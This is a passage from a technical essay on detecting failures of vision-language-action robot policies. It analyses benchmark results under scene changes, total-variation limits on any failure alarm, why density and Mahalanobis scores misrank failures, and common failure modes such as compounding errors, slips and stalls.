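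Knowing both the task and the type of change isn't enough to predict whether a policy will succeed either, since each of the 70 combinations included both successes and failures.

We can't tell from these figures how many of the seven changes are benign, because that requires the failure rate in familiar conditions, and Zhu and colleagues report outcomes only for altered ones. Fei and colleagues measured a failure rate of 23.5% for OpenVLA on unaltered LIBERO tasks of all kinds, so some of the failures in altered scenes would probably have happened anyway. If the rate on these ten tasks is similar, the layout changes added about 4 percentage points, which would be benign at a tolerance of 5, and the camera changes added more than 50.

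### The same change under different policies

Fei and colleagues tested ten policies on the same kinds of change, and the results varied widely. Under lighting changes, the initial analysis in their LIBERO-Plus paper gives success rates of 4.4% for OpenVLA and 79.6% for $\pi_0$. On the final benchmark, the rates are 8.1% and 85.0%. The gap is at least 75 points in both sets of results. A commonly repeated comparison, which Zhang and colleagues also list, combines OpenVLA's 8.1% from the final benchmark with $\pi_0$'s 79.6% from the initial analysis.

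OpenVLA has only a fixed camera, which may explain much of its trouble with lighting. Newer policies do better on some changes than on others. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) introduces MCF-Proto, a policy that expresses its actions relative to a local frame computed from the current observation. In fixed world coordinates, the same grasp can require very different action values after the geometry changes. The local frame accounts for part of that difference before the policy computes its commands. The table compares success rates on the final benchmark.

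| Policy | Lighting | Camera viewpoint | Robot's starting pose | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 8.1% | 0.8% | 3.5% | 28.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 88.7% | 56.4% | 31.9% | 74.2% |
| $\pi_0$ | 85.0% | 13.8% | 6.0% | 68.9% |
| MCF-Proto | 98.3% | 69.7% | 66.0% | 82.1% |
| *ΔWAM* | 86.8% | 60.9% | 96.2% | 58.4% |

An unusual starting pose almost always makes $\pi_0$ fail but affects ΔWAM only slightly, while ΔWAM does worse than $\pi_0$ when the layout changes. A monitor tuned to one policy's weaknesses could therefore mispredict another policy's failures, even in the same scenes.

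Training on similar changes can also make a shift benign. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 trajectories with varied camera angles, lighting, backgrounds and other conditions. Its success rate under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Under altered starting poses, which the new data did not include, it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The test camera angles were less novel to the retrained policy because they differed by only about 5° from angles in its training data.

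More severe changes are not always more harmful. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested GR00T-N1.7, another VLA, at three levels of severity. Success fell from 63% to 46% to 29% as the camera moved further, but with added objects it rose from 72% to 78.5% to 81.5%.

These rates don't measure how often novelty is harmless in general, because they depend on which changes the researchers sampled. Fei and colleagues removed altered tasks that all or most of their policies could solve, so their benchmark leaves out many harmless changes. Zhu and colleagues used the same categories of change but chose their own settings. On LIBERO-Spatial, OpenVLA succeeded in 19.4% of rollouts in the benchmark and 53.6% in Zhu and colleagues' tests. The rates were 0% and 22.5% for camera changes, and 40.7% and 72.5% for layout changes.

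### Averages that hide failures

A shift can be benign on average and still ruin the task for some object positions. Suppose a robot picks up a cup from any of 20 equally common positions and fails 4% of the time at each. A new lamp casts a shadow over one position, where the failure rate jumps to 84%. The overall failure rate rises by only 80/20 = 4 percentage points, so the shift counts as benign under a tolerance of 5 points. But someone who always leaves the cup in the shadowed position will see the robot fail 84% of the time. Shadows do cause such errors. Fei and colleagues show rollouts in which a moved light source led the policy to misplace the target.

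The policies' results also vary widely between groups of tasks. With altered lighting, for example, UniVLA succeeded in 69.0% of rollouts overall, but in 96.6% on the spatial tasks and only 25.6% on the tasks that vary the object.

To rule this out, one can require $p_1 \le p_0 + \varepsilon$ separately for each position or task. This takes many more rollouts, since 50 for each of the 20 cup positions makes 1,000. Benchmarks rarely provide this much detail. Under the protocol that *DIVA* (2026) follows for LIBERO-Plus, each of the 10,030 altered tasks runs once, including 1,142 with altered lighting. From one failure, we can't tell whether that lighting makes failure more likely or the policy failed by chance.

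Two changes together can also lower success more than testing each one separately would suggest. In 2,000 trials per condition, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 85.75% of rollouts with a new background and 57.3% with a new camera viewpoint. If the two effects multiplied, 49% of rollouts would succeed with both changes, but the measured rate was 37.7%.

Averaging over time has a similar effect. When conditions drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas track the average risk over all the data so far. Suppose a robot has a 4% failure rate for 200 rollouts, and then its camera slips and the rate rises to 30%. After 40 more rollouts, the expected average is 8.3%, within 5 points of the original rate.

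### Slower and rougher successes

Success is also a poor measure of how well the robot did the job. In one of Zhu and colleagues' rollouts with altered lighting, the robot paused briefly at the grasp, then secured the object and finished after 103 actions. In another, with a new background, nothing looked wrong after 60 actions, but the robot barely moved from about action 68 to action 180 and ran out of time.

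The limit in these tests was 220 actions. Of the 751 successful rollouts, 525 finished within 120 actions and 226 took longer. A limit of 120 would have made those 226 failures and raised the overall failure rate from 46.4% to 62.5%. Some of them might have been just as slow in familiar scenes, but when a change does slow the robot, whether it is benign depends on the time limit.

Rough movement is an uncertain sign of failure. Overall, the gripper switched between opening and closing about twice as often in failed rollouts as in successful ones. But failed rollouts had the higher median switching rate in only 31 of the 70 combinations of task and change. The medians were equal in 29, and successful rollouts had the higher median in the other 10.

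An operator who cares about speed can include it in the definition of a harmful shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test works with any bounded loss, so the operator could set the loss to the fraction of the time limit used for a successful rollout and to 1 for a failed one. A lamp that doubles the time every task takes would then count as harmful under most reasonable tolerances, even if the robot never failed.

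## What a density score can reveal about failure

A policy that copes with unfamiliar scenes produces many unfamiliar embeddings in successful rollouts. This limits a monitor more when the embeddings of successes and failures overlap more.

### A ceiling for every alarm

Pick a moment in the task. Let $p_S$ be the probability density of the embedding at that moment in rollouts that go on to succeed, and $p_F$ the density in rollouts that go on to fail. Any alarm based on this embedding amounts to choosing a region $A$ of the embedding space and raising the alarm whenever the embedding falls inside it. The detection rate is the share of failures inside $A$, and the false alarm rate is the share of successes inside $A$. Therefore

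$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false alarm rate} = \int_A (p_F - p_S)\,dx \;\le\; \int_{p_F > p_S} (p_F - p_S)\,dx = \frac{1}{2}\int |p_F - p_S|\,dx.$$

The inequality holds because the difference is largest when $A$ contains every point where failures are denser than successes and no point where they are less dense. The last step holds because both densities integrate to 1, so the total amount by which $p_F$ exceeds $p_S$ equals the total amount by which it falls short.

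The right-hand side is the total variation distance (TV). It is 0 when successes and failures have the same distribution of embeddings and 1 when their embeddings never overlap. Balanced accuracy can't exceed $(1 + \text{TV})/2$.

The bound applies to density scores and to a classifier trained on a million labelled failures. Further processing of the embedding can't raise the bound; only new information can, such as another sensor or a longer memory. If the robot that sorts parts from two trays mixes up the bins equally often in both directions, TV is 0 for the embedding at the bin alone but 1 for the pair of embeddings at the tray and the bin.

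The bound also limits how early an alarm can come. If the monitor uses the whole history of the rollout, TV never decreases over time, because a monitor can always ignore the latest observations. An alarm before the decisive error can predict failure better than chance only if TV is already above zero at that point.

The two densities are unknown in practice, but a classifier trained on embeddings labelled by outcome can be used to estimate TV from below. The estimate is the classifier's detection rate minus its false alarm rate on held-out rollouts. The true TV may be higher, since a better classifier might achieve a larger difference.

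Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, ran a similar check on image classifiers, with familiar and OOD images in place of successes and failures. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both and treated its AUROC as the upper limit for any score based on those features. On new classes that resembled the training images, even with the largest network they tried, the AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect. They call this error irreducible, though a nonlinear classifier might remove some of it.

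A smaller experiment shows where such errors come from. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then tested it on pictures of dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537, because training had not required the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats.

### An example with four regions

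Suppose the embedding space has four regions of equal size. Successes usually land in A and B, seldom in C and never in D.

| Region | Successes | Failures | Successes after a benign change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.37 | 0 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| D | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Only regions C and D contain a larger share of the failures than of the successes, so the best alarm covers those two regions. It catches 60% of failures and raises a false alarm on 3% of successes. The bound is the difference between these rates, 0.57.

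The other 40% of failures are in region A, where successes are most common. A monitor could catch them by raising an alarm there too, but the false alarm rate would rise to 63%. The detection rate minus the false alarm rate would then be only 0.37.

Now someone puts a new cloth on the table. The policy succeeds as often as before, but 30% of its successes now land in region D. For simplicity, suppose the failures stay where they were. The alarm on C and D still catches 60% of them, but its false alarm rate is now 33%. The difference between the two rates falls to 0.27, which is also the new bound, so no other threshold or training method can do better with these embeddings.

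### Half of a ratio

TV limits the difference between the two rates. An operator may instead want to catch as many failures as possible at a fixed false alarm rate. The best way is to fill the alarm region with the places that hold the most failures per success, which means ranking embeddings by the ratio

$$r(x) = \frac{p_F(x)}{p_S(x)}$$

and raising an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. This result is known as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

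A monitor trained only on successes can estimate $p_S$ but not $p_F$. If failures are spread evenly over the embedding space, $p_F$ is constant, so the ratio $p_F/p_S$ rises exactly as the success density falls, and the density score is optimal. If failures are spread unevenly, the density score and the ratio may still give the same ranking on a particular task, provided the ratio rises wherever the success density falls, but a monitor can't check this using successes alone.

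In the four-region example before the change, the ratio ranks the regions D, C, A, B, while low success density ranks them D, C, B, A. Both rankings lead to the same best alarm. But if a monitor using the density ranking extends its alarm region beyond C and D, it next adds B, which contains 37% of the successes and no failures. The AUROC is 0.87 for the ratio and 0.72 for the density score.

Adding the new successes to the reference data stops the false alarms over the cloth, but in this example the monitor also stops catching the failures in D, which are half of all failures. The success density in D is now higher than in B, so the updated score ranks the regions C, B, D, A. Its best alarm covers only C, where the difference between the rates is $0.10 - 0.03 = 0.07$, although a difference of 0.27 is possible with the same embeddings.

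A more accurate density model doesn't solve this. Li and colleagues consider a single feature that follows a Gaussian with variance 1, with mean 0 for familiar data and mean 2 for the data the detector should catch. The ideal rule is to raise an alarm when the feature is large. A perfect model of the familiar data scores each value by its distance from 0, so it also gives high anomaly scores to values far below 0, where the data it should catch are even rarer than familiar data. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model, with its mean far below 0, gives higher anomaly scores to larger values and reaches 0.92, the best possible.

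The same thing happened with real features. Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class to the features of an image classifier, using the covariance of the data. OOD detection improved at every step as they deliberately worsened the fit by moving the covariance towards the identity matrix, which treats all features as uncorrelated and equally variable.

### Features that the actions ignore

Density scores also register changes that don't affect what the robot does. The VLAs that Seligmann and colleagues monitor end in a linear layer, which multiplies the last features $h$ by a matrix $W$ to produce an output. If a change in the scene moves the features by $d$, the output moves by $Wd$, so it stays the same whenever $Wd = 0$.

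A network has many more features than outputs, so many directions in feature space have no effect on the output. With 1,000 features and 7 outputs, for example, at least 993 independent directions have no effect. The Mahalanobis distance counts movement in all of them.

Take two uncorrelated features with mean 0 and variances 1 and 0.01, and let $W = [1, 0]$, so that the action equals the first feature. Starting from the mean, compare two displacements:

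| Displacement $d$ | Mahalanobis score | Change in the action |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.5) | $0.5^2/0.01 = 25$ | 0 |
| (1.5, 0) | $1.5^2/1 = 2.25$ | 1.5 |

If familiar features follow a Gaussian distribution, a threshold of 6 flags about 5% of them. At that threshold, the monitor flags the harmless displacement and misses the one that moves the robot. The second feature dominates the score because it hardly varied in the reference data. If it encodes table colour and every demonstration used the same table, any new table will look extreme.

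A flow-matching policy refines noise into actions over several steps. The linear layer outputs a single refinement step, and the network computes new features before the next one. The final actions are therefore certain to stay the same only if $Wd = 0$ at every step, but Seligmann and colleagues score only the features at the first step.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found a similar split in an image classifier. They used a network trained on CIFAR10 with 512 features in its last layer. They rotated these features into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions sorted by how much the data vary along them. If $y_i$ is an image's position along component $i$, measured from the mean, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the data along it, the squared Mahalanobis distance is simply

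$$d^2 = \sum_i \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

Dividing by a small variance makes a small movement count for a lot.

| Components used | Accuracy at naming the class | AUROC at detecting house numbers as OOD |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1% | 0.939 |
| The 9 with the most variance | 94.1% | 0.881 |
| The other 503 | 20.5% | 0.939 |

The AUROC of 0.881 comes from a version of the distance with a separate mean for each class. The other AUROCs come from the single-mean version, which is closer to what robot monitors use. The 503 components that contribute almost nothing to classification detect novelty as well as the full set. In this network, the distance detects novelty mainly through changes that the classifier doesn't use.

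Feature directions that don't affect a robot's actions can still hold evidence of failure, so a monitor that removes them may miss it. For example, if a robot drops a block and carries on as if it still held it, the camera features change but the actions don't. Removing features also can never raise the total variation bound.

Choosing the useful directions requires examples of what the monitor should catch. When Li and colleagues used the OOD images to choose the number of principal components, the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC rose by over 10 points on average. But the 32 components that worked well for one OOD dataset made detection worse on two others. A robot monitor fitted only to successes has no failures to guide the choice.

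### Density depends on the coordinates

Whether something is "spread evenly" depends on how one measures the space. In the four-region example, the updated monitor ranks region D as the second most familiar. If we rescale the embedding space so that D takes up 20 times its former volume and A, B and C stay the same, D still holds 30% of the successes, but its density falls to $0.30/20 = 0.015$, half the density of C. The ranking from least to most familiar becomes D, C, B, A, and the best alarm again achieves a difference of 0.27, although the robot, the policy and the rollouts have not changed.

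Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, turn this observation into a general result. Let $f$ be an invertible function that gives every point $x$ new coordinates $f(x)$. The density changes according to

$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x)) = \frac{p(x)}{|\det J_f(x)|},$$

where the determinant of the Jacobian matrix $J_f$ measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. Since $f$ is invertible, the new coordinates hold the same information. Le Lan and Dinh argue that with unlimited data and a perfect model, the answer to whether something is an anomaly shouldn't depend on them. For density scores it does, in two respects.

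- Any ranking is possible. Choose a continuous function $s(x)$ that stays above some positive number. There are coordinates in which the density at every point equals $s(x)$. The proof constructs them by leaving all coordinates but one unchanged and stretching the remaining one by the factor $p(x)/s(x)$. By the formula above, the new density is $p(x)$ divided by that factor, which is $s(x)$.
- Fixing the overall shape of the distribution doesn't help. Suppose the data must follow a standard Gaussian both before and after the change. With two or more dimensions, there is still a change of coordinates that swaps the densities of any two chosen points. Le Lan and Dinh map the data to a uniform distribution, rotate a small patch so that the two points trade places, and map everything back.

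So the true density isn't enough to distinguish an anomaly from a normal point without a reason to trust the coordinates. A density ratio avoids this problem because a change of coordinates divides $p_F$ and $p_S$ by the same factor, which cancels. Le Lan and Dinh note that an ordinary density score can be read as a density ratio in which the anomalies have a uniform density. Choosing the coordinates therefore amounts to guessing where the anomalies are.

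Only a nonlinear map can change how points rank by density, because it stretches some places more than others. A linear map that stretches or rotates the entire space changes every density by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. The Mahalanobis distance also stays the same if the added constant $\lambda$ is negligible, because the covariance adjusts to the map.

Xu and colleagues in effect compared two coordinate systems for the same robot data. Besides logpZO, they tested a score called lopO, which uses the same kind of flow network to compute the density of the embedding itself. In the exact version of the method, with $z$ the noise that matches embedding $x$,

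$$\log p(x) = \log p(z) + \log \left|\det \frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The lopO score includes the last term, the local stretching, and logpZO leaves it out, so the two can rank the same embeddings differently. Xu and colleagues expected logpZO to do better because the stretching term is hard to estimate in high dimensions, and logpZO was the best of their scores overall. Le Lan and Dinh's second result applies directly to logpZO, because a Gaussian noise distribution doesn't determine which embeddings are mapped to unlikely noise.

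### Are learned features arbitrary coordinates?

The best reply to Le Lan and Dinh is that a policy learns its features from demonstrations because they help it choose actions, and nobody picks them to fool a density score. Features learned this way might place similar situations close together and failures at the sparse edges. Le Lan and Dinh themselves say that, to their knowledge, people rarely tamper with input features to mislead density methods.

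Some evidence suggests that density scores can help reveal failures when they are computed on suitable features. *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models* (Shao, Song and Ermon, 2020) fitted a density model to the features of image classifiers and found that errors tend to occur where the features have low probability. This held for ordinary test images, OOD images and adversarial attacks. Without suitable features, the scores can mislead. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020), a normalizing flow, which is a type of density model, was trained on pictures of clothing but gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing. The paper attributes this to the flow's reliance on correlations between neighbouring pixels. Detection improved when the flow's architecture was changed to favour the content of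 the images.

So the choice of features matters a great deal, and learned features are often a good choice. But training determines these features only as far as the task requires. In the example with $W = [1, 0]$, replacing the second feature with any invertible function of itself would leave the policy's actions and its fit to the demonstrations unchanged, but could change the density ranking. Starting weights, network design and earlier training constrain such features in practice, but none of these is designed to make failures unlikely.

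Le Lan and Dinh also point out that their construction works even on a representation that contains only task-relevant information. Their theorem shows what a density score can't guarantee, but it doesn't show how often the score is wrong.

### Appearance changes and new classes

Tests on image classifiers show which kinds of novelty affect density scores most. Earlier benchmarks had mixed new classes with changes in appearance that leave the correct label the same, and *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) separated the two.

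For the new classes, they collected 31,807 images from 637 classes outside the 1,000 that the classifiers had learned. The images came from ImageNet, the larger collection that also supplied the training photographs, so the two sets looked alike. They spent 20 hours selecting the classes by hand and left out pairs that people can hardly tell apart, such as violin and viola. For changes in appearance, they used three existing sets of images from the familiar classes: corrupted photographs, renditions such as cartoons and toys, and sketches.

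The study tested nine detectors on 13 networks. The simplest, maximum softmax probability, treats a low probability for the classifier's top answer as a warning. Others, including the Mahalanobis distance, use internal features. When a new-class image was paired with an ordinary photograph of a familiar class, the Mahalanobis distance gave the new-class image the higher novelty score in 64.8% of pairs. That figure fell to 43.6% when the familiar image was a corrupted photograph, 37.8% when it was a rendition and 30.7% when it was a sketch. The detector therefore usually rated a sketch of a familiar object as more novel than a photograph of an object that the classifier had never learned.

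Yang and colleagues then set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of the new-class images and counted how many correctly classified images the detector also rejected.

| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 18% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| ViM, which combines features and outputs | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.0% | 91.7% | 80.2% |
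| Distance to the nearest training features | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |

The Mahalanobis distance detector rejected a larger share of the corrupted photographs that the classifier got right than of the images from new classes, which the classifier was bound to get wrong. Even the simplest detector rejected over half of the correctly classified corrupted photographs.

Sketches and cartoons may be further from the training data than the new classes are. To account for this, the team used a separate network to measure each image's distance from its nearest training image, and compared renditions and new classes at similar distances. Three newer detectors, including ViM, still picked out renditions more easily. Maximum softmax probability showed no significant difference.

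For example, the classifier correctly identified an ostrich in one photograph with nearly 100% confidence, and ViM rated the picture as more familiar than over 99% of the new-class images. After the team zoomed in, the classifier was still right with 98% confidence, but ViM rated the picture as more familiar than only 61.6% of those images.

Some of this sensitivity doesn't come from training. Yang and colleagues ran detectors on networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so they have no familiar data and the detectors should perform at chance. They did for the new classes, but they scored blurred images as novel and noisy ones as familiar.

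Maximum softmax probability beat all the other detectors at detecting the classifier's errors, with every new-class image counted as an error. On sketches mixed with new classes, its AUROC was 0.768, while the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.510, close to chance. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) reports a similar reversal in medical imaging, where feature-based scores were better at detecting OOD images but scores based on the network's confidence were better at detecting its errors.

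*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* concludes that most detection methods are sensitive to changes in meaning, though strong changes in appearance also affect them. This is compatible with the results on ImageNet-OOD, where nearly every detector did better than chance at telling new classes from ordinary photographs. Detectors have trouble when familiar objects also change in appearance.

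The same mechanism applies to robots. Robot monitors use the same Mahalanobis distance on the same kind of learned features, and a change in lighting may not affect a policy, just as a zoom may not affect a classifier. A monitor tested only in familiar lighting could therefore seem to detect failures well, then raise false alarms on most successful runs under a new lamp. The percentages don't transfer to robots, and neither does the simplest remedy, because a policy that generates continuous actions has no probability for its top answer.

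A new class is also a poor proxy for a robot failure, because a classifier is always wrong about a class it has no label for, whereas a policy may handle a towel of a new colour without trouble. At the start of a rollout, failures are therefore harder for a density score to detect than new classes. Detection can become easier later, because the robot's mistakes change what its cameras see and can push TV close to 1, but this may happen only after the decisive error.

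## Failures that begin in familiar conditions

Robot policies fail fairly often even when nothing about the scene is new. Xu and colleagues ran one policy 1,000 times on each of four simulated tasks under familiar conditions. It failed in 2% of rollouts when moving a can from one bin to another, 10% when putting a square nut on a peg, 15% when passing a hammer between two arms and 23% when assembling a frame from several parts. A second policy, trained by a different method, failed in 2%, 7%, 16% and 18% of rollouts on the same tasks, in the same order.

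When a rollout starts in familiar conditions, a density score has nothing novel to detect. It can reveal the failure only if something unusual appears later, and the timing depends on how the failure develops. Six kinds of failure cover most cases: small errors that compound, mistakes at the moment of contact, hidden physical properties, stalls and loops, smooth execution of the wrong goal, and an unlucky sample from a random policy. These kinds overlap because some are causes and others describe the resulting behavior. For example, an unlucky sample can cause a missed grasp.

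### How often they occur

The slips, tilted placements and missed pickups on the square-nut task show that one policy can fail in several ways, but not how often each failure occurs.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger dataset, with 3,579 rollouts of two VLAs, GR00T-N1.7 and $\pi_{0.5}$, the successor to $\pi_0$. The AI model Gemini used the videos to sort each failure into one of ten modes, which the table merges into broader groups.

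| | $\pi_{0.5}$, LIBERO | GR00T, LIBERO | GR00T, LIBERO-X | GR00T, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed rollouts | 110 of 500 | 169 of 500 | 1,258 of 2,180 | 254 of 399 |
| Missed grasp, displaced object or bad placement | 49% | 47% | 30% | 78% |
| Stuck or too slow | 27% | 31% | 14% | 14% |
| Wrong object or wrong destination | 14% | 11% | 49% | 1% |
| Other, mostly doors, drawers and buttons | 10% | 11% | 7% | 7% |

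Some of these failures began in unfamiliar conditions. Both policies rarely failed on the standard LIBERO tasks, so the team partly blocked the camera's view in half of those rollouts. The team also used the first three levels of LIBERO-X, a benchmark with graded changes to the tasks. The real-robot column is probably the closest to familiar conditions, because the policy had trained on 510 demonstrations of the same eight tasks. Missed grasps made up 144 of the 254 real-robot failures.

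The mix of failure modes depends on the tasks. Choosing the wrong object was the most common mode on LIBERO-X, at 37% of failures, but was almost absent on the real robot. The labels describe only what is visible in the video, so we can't use them to count how many failures came from compounding errors, hidden properties or unlucky samples.

### Small errors that compound

An imitation policy learns from the states its demonstrators visited. A small mistake puts the robot in a slightly different state, where the policy has had less training and is more likely to make another. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how much these mistakes can compound.

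Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, and the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator at step $t$, measured in the states the demonstrator visits, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over all steps. The loss at each step is 1 if the robot is off course and 0 if it isn't.

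1. Until its first mistake, the policy has taken exactly the demonstrator's actions, so it is still on the demonstrator's path. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$.
2. After that mistake, the demonstrations place no limit on what the policy does. In the worst case it stays off course until the end, which costs $T-t+1$.
3. Adding up over all possible times of the first mistake gives

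$$\text{expected cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon.$$

If every mistake affected only its own step, the expected cost would be $T\varepsilon$. The extra factor of $T$ arises because the policy never recovers from a mistake, so doubling the length of a task can quadruple the expected cost.

A policy with an independent 1% chance of a mistake at each of 50 steps has a $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 40%, chance of making at least one. A robot that never recovered would spend about 11 steps off course on average, compared with half a step if each mistake lasted one step. Real policies recover from many mistakes. A failure rate of 10% over 50 steps, for example, corresponds to a 0.2% chance per step of a mistake that the policy can't undo.

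This argument counts an action as either right or wrong, but robot actions are continuous, and a learned action almost never matches the demonstrator's exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that when a smooth, deterministic policy learns only from demonstrations, its errors in operation can exceed its errors on the training data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even when disturbances to the system die out quickly and the demonstrator is also smooth and deterministic.

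Errors can grow this way in the toy model of the gripper. If the image adds no new error, the gripper's distance from the correct position follows $e_{t+1} = (1-k)\,e_t$, where $k$ is the fraction that the policy corrects at each step. If the demonstrators never strayed from their paths, the data contain no examples of returning to one, so training doesn't determine $k$. A policy with $k = -0.1$ increases the error by 10% at each step, and a deviation of 0.1 mm becomes 11.7 mm after 50 steps.

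The theorem doesn't cover policies that respond abruptly to small changes, use the history of the rollout, or have randomness that varies strongly with the state, and it doesn't apply if the demonstrations are spread widely enough. Simchowitz and colleagues use these exceptions to explain why action chunks and diffusion policies, which generate actions from noise, work well in practice. Most of the policies discussed here use action chunks, diffusion, or both, so their errors need not grow exponentially.

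A density score is better suited to detecting compounding error than the other kinds of failure, because the robot drifts away from the reference data. Whether the alarm comes in time depends on how much deviation the task tolerates. Suppose gripper positions vary between demonstrations with a standard deviation of 2 mm, and the monitor raises an alarm at three standard deviations, or 6 mm. In the toy model, the error reaches 6 mm at step 43. If the task tolerates 10 mm, the decisive error comes at step 49, six steps after the alarm. If the task tolerates only 4 mm, the decisive error comes at step 39, four steps before the alarm.

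A density score can predict this kind of failure only if the task tolerates more deviation than the demonstrations contain. Pushing a towel into a corner may be such a task, but fitting a nut over a close-fitting peg probably isn't, because even a deviation within the range of the demonstrations can cause failure.

### Slips and near-miss grasps

Contact turns a small difference in position into a large difference in outcome. A gripper a few millimetres too far to one side of a handle looks much like one that is about to succeed, but its fingers close on nothing. From then on, the embeddings can differ from those of a successful grasp because the fingers close further than usual, the object stays on the table, and the arm rises without it.

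When the nut and the hammer were dropped, Xu and colleagues' logpZO score jumped at the moment of the slip. On the real robot, alarms came as the left arm failed to complete the first fold of the towel and as a second fold went wrong. These alarms are useful, but they detect failures rather than predict them, because the slip or the botched fold was itself the decisive error.

The team also noticed that their learned scores sometimes relied more on simple facts about the robot's state, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. That helps detect when the robot drops something. It probably helps less with a nut left tilted on the peg, because the gripper opens just as it does in a success and only the images differ. A gripper closed on nothing can also look familiar if the demonstrators sometimes missed and tried again.

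Other scores based on familiarity did worse. One measured the distance from an embedding to the nearest of 64 cluster centres in the training data. On the square-nut task under familiar conditions, it marked most rollouts as successes because failed and successful rollouts had similar scores. Xu and colleagues also found that the scores they computed without training a network worked better in changed conditions than in familiar ones. They suspect that a failure in an altered scene is easier to tell apart from a success in a familiar one. If so, tests in altered scenes overstate how well these scores detect failures in familiar scenes.

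Podolinsky and colleagues tested whether any score could warn of a failure before their real robot's gripper closed. They labelled the moment when each mistake became apparent and counted only alarms at or before it. They then averaged the share of failures caught over false alarm rates from 0 to 40%, so random alarms would score about 20%. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance scored 43% on new rollouts of tasks that it had been fitted to. On tasks that the policy had trained on but the detector had not been fitted to, it scored 19.6%, no better than chance. The best detector of any type reached only 25.8% on those tasks.

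This detector compared the distance to successful steps with the distance to failed ones, so it had more information than a density score fitted only to successes. Its better result on the tasks it was fitted to may not come from detecting signs of an approaching mistake, because if some tasks fail more often than others, a detector can do better than chance just by recognising the task. The scores on left-out tasks vary a lot between runs, but they give little reason to expect a warning before a missed grasp.

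### Hidden physical properties

Suppose a gripper squeezes a block from two sides with a force of 5 N on each. The block stays in the gripper if friction can carry its weight, which requires

$$2\mu N \ge mg,$$

where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction, $N$ the force on each side, $m$ the mass and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. A 0.2 kg block needs a coefficient of at least 0.20. If the blocks in training had a coefficient of 0.5, the policy could always lift them with this force. A waxed block with a coefficient of 0.15 will slip. So will a block with the usual surface that weighs 0.6 kg, since it needs a coefficient of 0.59.

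Before the lift, the cameras and joint sensors may give the same readings for all three blocks. In that case, the total variation distance between successes and failures is zero, and the slip is the first evidence of failure. A heavy block might be detectable slightly earlier if the arm lags behind its commands and the embedding includes that lag.

A monitor can detect such mismatches more easily if it takes the robot's commands into account, as Huang and colleagues' surgical monitor does. Cable-driven surgical instruments don't always move as commanded, and the team also deliberately introduced hidden problems. In some test rollouts they held the tissue in place so it could not move when the robot pulled it, and in others they changed how far the instrument moved in response to each command.

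The score compares each image with the four actions before it, which take about 0.4 seconds on the real robot. It can change when tissue fails to move as expected, even if an image of motionless tissue is ordinary by itself. But the robot must first pull on the tissue, so the score can't warn of the problem before contact.

Liquids and loose materials are also difficult because small physical differences can change the outcome of the same movement. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) included a test in which a real robot arm pours coffee beans into a bowl without spilling any. Their monitor estimates task progress from the policy's features and raises an alarm when progress falls behind schedule. Its AUROC for individual frames was 0.26 on the coffee bean task, compared with 0.66 to 0.92 on the other five tasks.

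Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that the policy's features may not change enough to reveal the failure, because the beans can spill by chance even when the robot's actions are in-distribution, and the spilled beans take up only a small part of the image.

Other results from the same experiments don't fit this explanation well. The logpZO score reached 0.74 on the coffee beans using the same features, and the paper's own monitor reached 0.84 when the training data left out some of the tasks, including this one. A missing signal would also give an AUROC of about 0.5. An AUROC of 0.26 means that the monitor usually scored failure frames lower than normal ones, and reversing the score would give 0.74. The policy may have carried on after the spill and seemed to be ahead of schedule, which this monitor does not treat as a problem.

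The logpZO result doesn't show that a density score can predict a spill, though. The team marked every frame from the spill to the end of the rollout as a failure. These frames come late, so a score that rises during any rollout, successful or not, would also tend to rank them above normal frames. With only 10 failed and 10 successful rollouts per task, one or two unusual rollouts could change the result considerably.

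### Stalls and loops

Many policies base each action on only the latest one or two observations. If the robot hovers over a block and the next action leaves it where it is, the policy chooses again from nearly the same observation. A policy that samples its actions may eventually move the robot away. But if the chance of this is 2% per planning step, the probability that the robot is still stuck after 50 steps is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%.

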